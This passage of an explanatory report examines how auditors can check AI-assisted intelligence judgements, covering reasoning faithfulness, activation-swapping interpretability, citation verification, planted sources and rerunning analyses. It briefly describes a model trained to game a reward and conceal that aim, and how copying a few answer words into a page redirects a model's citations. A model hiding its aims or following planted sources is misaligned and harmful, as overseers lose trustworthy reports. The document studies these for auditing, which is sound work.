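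Results from one system may not hold for another. *Lie to Me* reports that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, and that some model families are much easier to monitor through their reasoning than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

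Parcalabescu and Frank raised a more basic objection in 2024, arguing that the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. A failed test is still informative, because an explanation is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer. But a model can pass every test researchers have devised and still leave out an influence that nobody tested for.

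These experiments don't show whether people or models explain themselves better. The 13 per cent of swaps that people noticed and the 17.9 per cent disclosure rate measure different things, and researchers chose the hidden influences in both kinds of experiment. Neither figure measures how often an analyst or a model omits something important in ordinary work.

### Looking inside a model

A model's explanation is only part of its output, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the calculations that produce the output. When a model processes text about Norvia, a pattern in the numbers it calculates might stand for cranes, even though no single weight does.

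A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it calculates a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched these activations for concepts that a model was ready to put into words. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, and their method has four steps:

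1. *Find the pattern for each word.* The researchers measured how a small change in the activation at one layer, *h*, would change the activation at the last layer, *f*, which determines the next word. They averaged this effect, ∂*f*/∂*h*, over later positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts. The averaging picks out patterns that generally make a word more likely, now or later, and not just in one passage.
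2. *Read the activation.* They gave the model a new prompt and ranked the words that its activations favoured. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
3. *Alter it.* They exchanged the amount of the "spider" pattern in the activation for the amount of the "ant" pattern, and left everything else as it was.
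4. *Observe the effect.* The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that each needed one unstated step. Swapping the unstated concept for another of the same kind produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "6". Swapping the hidden concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the concept first and worked out the answer from it. The concept swaps are better evidence than a stated explanation because they show that changing the concept changes the result.

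The last two steps matter because a model can represent something without using it for the task. When the researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever they asked it to do. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when they asked which language the passage was in. When they asked for a famous author in that language, the swap made Sonnet name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked Sonnet to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap. An auditor who found "warship" among the readings would therefore have to alter it and check whether the forecast changed before concluding that it had affected the forecast.

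The method can also reveal influences that a model conceals. Other researchers had trained a model to bias its answers in ways it had learned would earn a higher score in training, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They also trained it to hide this aim. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the model's readings even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23, and never found them in a comparison model without the hidden aim. However, they already knew about the aim and which words to count, whereas an auditor who suspected nothing would have to notice two words among many.

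### From spiders to shipyards

An intelligence judgement is much harder to explain than a sum or a question about spiders. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are lists of separate words, with no indication of how the words fit together. The auditor of the Norvia paragraph needs to know whether the model had connected the cranes with the warships or with the ferries, and a list containing "cranes", "warships" and "ferries" would not show this.

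The readings also miss concepts that have no single-word name, and some make no sense to the researchers. In a broader test, the researchers swapped a country, month, animal or number in prompts that asked for different facts about it. The expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. In most of the failures, the original concept had already been weak in the readings.

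Other methods have different drawbacks. Attribution graphs trace which internal features contributed to a particular output, so they come closer to a record of one judgement. But researchers must first train another system to identify the features and then work out what each one means. Some newer methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences, which can express how concepts relate to one another. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these descriptions may include things that are not in the activation, so an auditor would have to ask whether the description was faithful, just as with the model's own explanation.

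Most of the experiments that altered a hidden step used a sentence or a short passage. The researchers also read activations from transcripts several thousand tokens long, but only to look for particular signs, such as whether "fictional" appeared while the model was playing a character. They did not reconstruct how a model combined dozens of conflicting reports into one probability. Their results could help an auditor with access to the model's activations test a specific suspicion about a long judgement drawn from many documents, but they fall well short of explaining the whole judgement.

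### What an auditor may infer

An auditor can find fault with an argument without knowing whether it is faithful. Suppose the model's chain of thought contains the argument that the yard is hiring welders and has new cranes, so it will probably build warships. The auditor can see that the contractor reported only a request to hire, and that the argument leaves out the possibility of ferries. The stated reasons do not justify "probably", whatever produced the judgement. An auditor can check a human analyst's written argument in the same way.

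It is much harder to conclude anything from reasoning that looks sound. Suppose the auditor suspects that last year's forecast influenced the answer, and puts the chance at *p* before reading the reasoning. Let *d* be the chance that the reasoning would mention the forecast if it had mattered, and assume that the reasoning would never mention it otherwise. If the reasoning does not mention it, the chance that it mattered becomes

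*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 50 per cent and *d* is 20 per cent, the result is 44 per cent, so the auditor has learned very little. If *d* were 90 per cent, the result would be 9 per cent. The same formula applies to human analysts, but nobody has measured *d* for them. A rate measured for one model and one kind of hint may also be badly wrong for another model or kind of hint.

The calculation also covers only an influence that the auditor thought of. Suppose there were ten independent possible influences, and the lack of any mention of each one reduced the chance that it had mattered to 5 per cent. The chance that none had mattered would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. An auditor therefore cannot be sure from stated reasoning that nothing else affected a judgement, even when every sentence in it is true.

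If the reasoning mentions last year's forecast, the auditor has a better lead, but not proof that the forecast influenced the judgement. Readers in Nisbett and Wilson's study said a passage had affected them when it had made no difference. The next step would be to rerun the analysis without the forecast and see whether the judgement changes.

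## Whether automated checks find weak sources and hidden assumptions

A citation is a kind of stated reason, but one that an auditor can compare with a document. Software can make thousands of such comparisons in the time a person needs for a few. Checking a citation can mean any of four things, though:

- *Existence.* Is there a document at the address, or under the number, that the citation gives?
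- *Support.* Does the document contain what the sentence claims?
- *Influence.* Did the document help to produce the sentence, or did the author attach it afterwards?
- *Reliability.* Did the document's own author know the facts and report them honestly?

The Norvia sentence about hiring welders cites a real report, but that report mentions only a request to hire, so it doesn't support the sentence. Curveball's reports existed and supported what analysts wrote, but he had made the story up.

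*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It cites SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation of medical answers from language models. In that evaluation, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve documents.

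### Invented addresses

Language models sometimes cite web pages that have never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often. Their software requested each cited page and, if nothing came back, searched for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If the archive had no copy either, they counted the address as invented. This method would also count a real page as invented if it failed to load and had never been archived, so the results are estimates.

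Across ten systems, between 3 and 13 per cent of the web addresses they cited were invented. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Google's agent invented 13.3 per cent of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5 per cent. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed.

This fault was easy to reduce. The researchers wrote an 83-line link checker and let three newer models use it to correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. A smaller model ran the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

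An intelligence agency with permanent report numbers has an easier task, since its software only has to look up the number. The software would still accept a real number attached to the wrong report.

### Whether the source supports the statement

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the EBU reported that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions.

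Gemini raised the average considerably. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72 per cent of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25 per cent for each of the other assistants. The journalists evaluated the answers in June and July 2025, so the rates may not hold for later versions.

The kinds of error matter more for intelligence than the rates. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, describes an answer in which ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", when the cited source had suggested he lacked "preparation". In another, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A model could make the same mistake in an assessment by treating a lack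 of reports about ferries as evidence that the Veda yard was not building them.

Software can now look for such errors by giving a second language model the statement and its source and asking whether they agree. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accountancy firm PwC tested 14 models this way on research questions that required web searches. The researchers scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

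For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of the linked pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the statements that cited them. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would probably have thought the citations were much better than they were.

The researchers then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. (A tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a web search.) The table shows the percentage of cited statements that passed the support check:

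| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

This complicates the argument that logs make audits easier. An auditor could use a log of 150 searches to see what the system consulted, but in this experiment the systems that searched most also misreported their sources most. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them.

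The absolute scores are probably too low. The judging model failed statements that the source contradicted or didn't mention, but also statements it was unsure about. The software applied a single citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the drafting model may not have meant to cite. The researchers also reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judging model's verdicts by hand and reported no error rate for them. These problems make the scores less certain, but they don't obviously explain why one model's score fell so much further than the other's.

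### Finding the step that went wrong

An auditor who finds an unsupported sentence will want to know how it got into the draft. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems that each divide the work among several AI agents. Searcher agents collect and condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from what the searchers found, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Checking software compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, to separate mistakes the agent introduced from those already in its material.

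It sorted the agent's mistakes into four types: making claims its inputs did not support, relying on uncited material, omitting citations altogether, and giving only some of the necessary citations. Relying on uncited material resembles layering, because a claim moves into the next document and can't be traced back to its source.

Agents made few mistakes when they copied from or summarised a single document. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8 per cent of copied passages lost necessary context, but 62.0 per cent of sentences that summarised all the results of a search contained a mistake. The orchestrator introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation errors.

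This kind of tracing is hard to do with human analysts, who rarely keep every note they exchange. It also helped the researchers improve a system. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original passages instead of the researchers' notes, which raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 per cent.

However, the tracing depends on a language model. Two people labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third settling disagreements, and the software chose the same label 76 per cent of the time. With only 50 sentences, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 86 per cent. Some of the mismatches may have been on sentences that were hard to label, since there were six labels and the people sometimes disagreed too.

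### Caveats that disappear

A summary can cite the right document and report its main point while leaving out a condition. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted three ways in which a summary could widen a claim:

- It dropped a quantity, so that a result about some patients became a result about patients in general.
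- It changed the past tense to the present, so that something true of the people in one study became true now.
- It turned a finding into a recommendation.

In one test, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained such a broad conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them did. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries experts wrote for doctors.

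A broad conclusion is not necessarily false, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified it. They tested only models available up to March 2025. The changes they counted would still matter in an intelligence summary. For example, a model could turn "managers asked in March for permission to hire" into "managers are hiring" by changing the tense and leaving out the date and the request.

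Software can check directly whether a summary has dropped uncertainty that was in its source. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) describes a test for medical notes, in which a model summarises a patient's record for the next clinician. For each uncertain diagnosis in the record, the software checks whether the summary mentions the diagnosis and whether it expresses the same degree of uncertainty. It also counts cases where the summary expresses more uncertainty than the record.

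A similar check could work well on finished intelligence, because Directive 203 assigns fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely". If a new assessment changes an earlier "likely" to "almost certainly", a program can flag the change without a language model. Raw reports are harder to check because they don't necessarily use the same scale. A check that compares a sentence only with the passage it cites would also miss a caveat recorded elsewhere, such as a fabrication notice in a separate file.

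### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose an assessment has 300 cited statements, and the sources fail to support 30 of them. A checker catches 80 per cent of the unsupported statements and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 270 supported ones. It catches 24, misses 6 and raises about 14 false alarms. A person who reads the 38 or so flagged statements against their sources can correct most of the errors without checking the other 262.

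Now suppose the checker tends to misread sources in the same way as the model that wrote the draft. If this halves its catch rate, the results look like this:

| | Catches 80% | Catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements caught | 24 | 12 |
| Unsupported statements missed | 6 | 18 |
| False alarms | About 14 | About 14 |
| Flags that are correct | 64% | 47% |
| Unflagged statements that are unsupported | 2% | 7% |

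The weaker checker raises about 26 flags instead of 38, so a manager who sees only the flags might conclude that the draft has improved.

A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each missed 20 per cent of the 30 unsupported statements, together they would miss 4 per cent, or about one statement, but they would also raise about 26 false alarms. If both misread the same six sources, the second would add false alarms without catching any more unsupported statements.

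A model that checks an analysis may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used as a judge may favour its own output. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as their judge, and MS-Agent, one of the systems it judged, also used GPT-5 mini to write its chapters. Hirsch and colleagues compared the judge with human labels only for AI-Q, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge was more lenient towards text written by GPT-5 mini.

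The number of errors that remain also depends on how many the draft contains. If 40 per cent of the statements were unsupported, as for some of the models Onweller and colleagues tested, even the better checker would miss 24 of 120. An agency could estimate the catch rate on its own material by altering some sound statements so that their sources no longer supported them, then counting how many the checker found. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were more obvious than those that models make.

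### Citations added afterwards

A citation can pass the support check even if the model didn't use the document to produce its answer. For example, a language model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training, then cite any retrieved page that mentions Berlin. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

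Human authors do this too when they write a sentence from memory and then look for a report to cite in the endnote. An auditor who relies on that endnote will be wrong about what the judgement depends on. If the agency later withdraws the cited report, it may correct the endnote without addressing the sentence's real basis, which might be a ten-year-old article in the model's training text.

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the figure to current systems in general, but 57 per cent is the top of a range from one set of experiments, and later work gives reason to treat it with caution.

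Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reproduced the experiment with a much smaller model and added a control. Their test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one passage for each sentence. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him.
2. The researchers copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage the model had not cited, a plot summary of a Batman television episode.
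3. They asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

Citations moved in this way for 145 of 1,123 statements (13 per cent) from questions based on Wikipedia and 25 of 864 statements (3 per cent) from questions based on other web pages. None of these citations moved without the four extra words.

In another version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time. These rates are not evidence of post-rationalisation, because the researchers had chosen passages the model already cited, and it cited them every time without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the original study reported rates without subtracting a baseline measured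 without planted words.

They conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. Their results support only the narrower claim that a few matching words can redirect about that many citations. The model may have used the Ledger article properly the first time, and it may have post-rationalised other citations that the planted words did not change.

The researchers also tested three versions of the model that had been trained to search for information and rewarded for correct answers. These versions moved their citations about as often as the original did. The experiment could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

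*The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a more direct measure of influence, which puts the source-removal test into a formula. For a claim *c* and a document *d*, the score is

P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

If the claim that the yard is hiring appears in 90 per cent of a model's answers when the model is given the contractor's report and in 20 per cent when it is not, the score is the difference, 0.7. If the claim appears 90 per cent of the time either way, the score is zero, and the cited report may have had no effect on the claim. The score can also be zero because a second report contains the same information, so the auditor would have to remove both reports before drawing a conclusion.

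### Documents planted to deceive

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants Norvia's neighbours to believe that new warships are coming. It posts a fake request for naval steel on a website where shipyards advertise for suppliers. An AI system retrieves the page, quotes it accurately and raises its forecast from 60 to 75 per cent. The citation passes checks on whether the page exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it and whether removing it would change the forecast, even though the information is false.

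Better performance on those three checks does not protect against a planted source, because a system that follows its sources closely will follow a planted one too. If three trade newsletters repeat the request for steel, software that counts sources may also report that four independent pages agree.

One of Khan and Bhuyan's tests suggests how little an adversary might need to change in a document to get it cited, although they did not study hostile documents. They replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and added four words from the model's answer. The model cited this passage for 110 of 1,987 statements, compared with 5 without the added words. Someone who could guess the wording of an answer might therefore attract citations to an otherwise irrelevant page. Checking whether the cited passage supports the statement could still catch many of these citations, because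 adding four words to an unrelated passage does not make it evidence for the statement.

Software can help a person judge whether a source is reliable, but it doesn't settle the question. It can look up whether an agency has issued a fabrication notice, flag pages that share whole sentences, and show that a website appeared only a week before the request for steel.

It can also estimate whether a machine wrote the text. Pang and colleagues describe one approach that calculates how likely various language models were to produce the text, which gives only a probability. Another looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some systems add as they write, and is more reliable when the pattern is present. Neither would establish whether the yard wanted steel, because an honest company may use a language model to write its notices and a spy may write a false one by hand.

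Someone still has to find out who posted the request, or compare it with evidence the foreign service could not have fabricated. Human analysts have the same problem, but they can ask a colleague to contact the yard or meet the source. A program that only reads documents has to rely on what others have written down.

### Comments on the reasoning

Citation checks do little to answer the third audit question, which assumptions a judgement depends on, because an unstated assumption has no endnote to check. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021), which applies Directive 203 to AI systems, defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". To find an unstated one, a reader has to notice that the evidence alone doesn't fully support the conclusion.

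The US government has paid for research on software that could do this. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced a programme called REASON in January 2023. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives Curveball as an example of the failures the programme was meant to prevent. IARPA planned to spend nearly four years developing tools that comment on an analyst's draft, and to have a separate team test them.

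On its web page for the REASON programme, IARPA compares the tools to a grammar checker. As the analyst writes, the software would suggest relevant evidence, including evidence against the judgement, and point out strengths and weaknesses in the argument. It would not write the report. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the programme defines weak reasoning as reasoning that fails to substantiate a judgement or contains logical flaws.

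A useful comment on the Norvia paragraph would be that the cranes might be for ferries, with a link to the ferry contract the analyst had set aside. This would address both the omitted source and the hidden assumption. The evidence search may be the more valuable part, because a critic who doesn't know about the ferries can only say that cranes have many uses.

IARPA's programme page lists no test results. Steven Rieber, the programme's manager, was optimistic at the launch, but IARPA said there was "no guarantee of success". Language models have improved greatly since then, so poor results from an early version would not show whether the idea works now. Good results would need to come from tests on realistic drafts.

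Part of finding hidden assumptions is selecting the ones that matter. The Norvia judgement also assumes that the satellite photographed the right yard, that the cranes work and that Norvia will keep its navy. A program could list fifty such premises, and the analyst would soon stop reading. To find the linchpins, the software could suppose that each premise is false and estimate how much the forecast probability would fall. If the cranes are for ferries, "probably" is no longer justified, so the premise about their purpose belongs at the top of the list. However, these estimates would come from a model, which could rank the premises badly if it is overconfident about what the cranes imply.

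### Models that grade drafts

Some of the checks against tradecraft standards that Defense One described for the CIA's AI "coworkers" are simple. A program can find a judgement without a probability word, or a sentence that states both likelihood and confidence. It is much harder to judge whether the analyst considered plausible alternatives, and a draft could satisfy a careless grader by mentioning one weak alternative and dismissing it.

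*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the research, criticizes most papers for treating drafting a report as equivalent to producing verified intelligence. It describes one study in which no model wrote acceptable reports on complex questions, such as who was behind a cyberattack. In another, a model improved drafts on politically contentious subjects by reviewing its own work for balance and factual consistency. But a model that misinterprets a source while writing may well repeat the error while reviewing.

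The usual way to test an automated grader is to compare its scores with an expert's. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes such a test for reports by security analysts who monitor computer networks. Veteran practitioners and a system called MESSALA both score the reports on five-point scales. Real reports are confidential, so the researchers also had a language model generate artificial ones, used a model to score their quality and discarded the weakest. This could make the test too easy, because the filter would remove reports that look poor to a model but good to an expert. It would still keep reports that look good to a model but poor to an expert. Only ten artificial reports remained, which is too few to show how often either kind of disagreement occurs.

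Agreement with one expert would not be enough for intelligence assessments, because human reviewers need several ratings to apply the tradecraft standards reliably. A better test would take old assessments with hidden assumptions that later proved false and count how many of those assumptions the software found without being told the outcome. The Iraq estimate, though the obvious candidate, would be a poor choice because a language model was almost certainly trained on the inquiries and could repeat their findings about the Samarra trucks. The test would need assessments whose failures have never become public, which only the agencies have.

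## Whether an analysis can be run again

A source-removal test, which repeats an analysis without one of its sources, ought to be easier with software than with people, because a program can start afresh with no memory of its first attempt. How much an auditor learns from any rerun depends on what is repeated:

- *Repeating a query.* The auditor enters the analyst's search for "Veda shipyard" and checks whether the database returns the same reports.
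- *Replay.* The auditor gives the same model version the same inputs and settings, and checks whether the same output returns.
- *Repeated runs.* The auditor runs the analysis many times and counts how often the model reaches the same judgement.

A keyword search follows fixed rules, so it returns the same list if the archive hasn't changed. If the archive has grown, an auditor can still reproduce an old search, provided the archive records when each report arrived and keeps earlier versions of reports that someone edits or withdraws. The auditor also needs to search with the analyst's permissions, because an auditor with a higher clearance might find reports the analyst couldn't open and wrongly conclude that the analyst overlooked them.

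Replaying an analysis from its log, with the same random choices, tests whether the log is complete and genuine. If the same paragraph comes back, the model can produce it from those documents. The judgement may still be atypical, because the same model might usually write "unlikely" when the random choices differ. Only repeated runs with different random choices would reveal this.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

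Some of the variation is deliberate. The software normally picks each next token at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens, and at a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable. Operators can also save the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), one of several recent papers that explain why neither step is enough to make a run repeatable, separates this randomness from differences in the arithmetic, which a seed does not control.

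Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced those differences to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 and 4 and then 1,000 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Starting with 1,000 and adding each 4 separately would give 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time.

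A commercial server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. For speed, its software changes the order of additions to suit the batch size, which can change how the results are rounded. The Norvia analyst's prompt could therefore produce slightly different numbers on a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday. Usually this has no visible effect. But if "likely" and "unlikely" are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which word the model chooses, and the rest of its answer then builds on that word.

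The lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, it got the same answer all 1,000 times.

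Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference was harmless. An auditor who compares texts word for word would still count it as a failed replay, so it makes sense to compare the judgements as well as the wording.

Reusing saved calculations can also affect the result. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, many servers reuse their calculations for that text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. The researchers set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, switching reuse on changed what happened in 37.4 per cent of tasks. When the researchers compressed the model's weights from 16 bits each to about four, the figure was 82.5 per cent.

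The researchers could make the server reproduce its output exactly by restoring what it had in memory. A log of prompts and settings would not include that memory, because it is not part of the request. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they found that some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no overall loss of accuracy.

### What exact replay costs

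Fixing the order of additions slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers. The first version with a fixed order took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that one request for an exactly repeatable answer could slow down the other requests processed with it. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the server had to use a slower method for the whole batch, and output fell to about 415.

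Their alternative lets the server generate text quickly and then check it. The server recalculates a short stretch of the answer in a fixed order, keeps the tokens that match, and goes back to the last match if any differ. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't have to be repeatable skip the check. An agency could therefore reserve the method for assessments that someone might audit.

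An agency that wants to use a slower but perfectly repeatable system has to choose it before the analysis runs. If the original answer came from a busy server, an auditor who reruns the analysis on the repeatable system may get an answer that is the same every time but differs from the original. That mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had altered the log.

### What else has to stay the same

Even if a model's arithmetic is perfectly repeatable, a rerun needs the same inputs to reproduce an answer. If the agency has replaced the model that ranks documents, the same query may bring up the ferry contract, which used to rank below the top eight. A live web page may have changed or disappeared. Many systems also place hidden instructions, often including the date, before the user's prompt, and an analyst who saves only the visible conversation will lose them.

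*ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes analysis software whose developers checked whether others could reproduce its results. They found that a model's name could come to refer to a newer version, so the name alone may not identify the version used. They also found that the software retrieved some details of each run from an outside folder and could fail without warning if the folder was missing.

When someone repeats an unchanged step, ForkSCOPE returns a stored copy of the model's earlier response. The copy is byte-for-byte identical, which is useful for checking everything the software did with that response. But the model hasn't run again, so we can't tell from the match whether it would give the same answer twice.

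Some logs don't keep the full text by default. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which looks for hazards in engineered systems, records the software version, model, temperature and seed. For each prompt and response, it stores a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and keeps the full text only if the user asks for it. If someone later produces a document and claims the model read it, an auditor can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches. A lost document can't be recovered from its hash, so an agency that circulates such a log to protect its secrets still needs to keep the originals.

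*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) omits the original prompts and responses from its released files. The paper acknowledges that other people can therefore verify the counts and recalculate the results, but can't replay the exchanges with the model.

### When a model is withdrawn

In 2026 US agencies faced the sudden loss of a major supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products* reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems. On 6 March the Defense Department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic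 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government-wide order is no longer in force. A federal judge in California suspended it in late March. Anthropic knew of six agencies that had already ended contracts or stopped using its products, according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. The same judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

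The Defense Department's own exclusion of Claude still stands. It also rests on a separate procurement law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a spokesperson cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the administration urged the judges on 18 November to refuse.

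The department includes the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. None of these accounts says whether their analysts used Claude for finished intelligence. If they did, anyone who wanted to replay the work would need:

- the exact model version, with its weights or a right to run them
- the software that served the model, its settings and a compatible computer
- the hidden instructions, the full prompt and the seed
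- a copy of every document, web page and tool result the model received
- the original output, for comparison.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so an agency would need the company's agreement to archive a copy. It would presumably also need an exception to the order, since an archived copy of Claude is still an Anthropic product.

An ordinary update can cause the same problem if the supplier retires the old version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court gave weight to Anthropic's ability, in theory, to update its software. The court was concerned about sabotage, but a well-meant update could also change a judgement about Norvia.

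An agency that can't keep the model can still keep all of the model's inputs and outputs. During the phase-out period, it can also rerun its most important assessments several times and test how removing sources changes the results, since neither will be possible afterwards.

A newer model is a poor substitute for this purpose. Its developer may have trained it on news from after the assessment, which could reveal whether Norvia built the warships. If it gives a better forecast from the same eight reports, the auditor can't tell whether the improvement came from better reasoning or from the later news.

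### How often the judgement recurs

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models the kind of task a junior analyst might do. The models had to write code that combined 12 years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identified reappointments, and tested whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times.

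Most completed runs found no statistically significant relationship, as a human analyst had. But the estimates varied in size and direction, even between runs with identical settings, and a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. The differences tended to start when the models prepared the data. Some left out files, and others sorted tied records differently, which changed the appointment that counted as a person's first.

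An auditor with the log of one run could follow all of these steps, find nothing wrong, and still not learn that other reasonable choices gave a different answer. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times, with models from at least two developers, and reporting how much the results vary.

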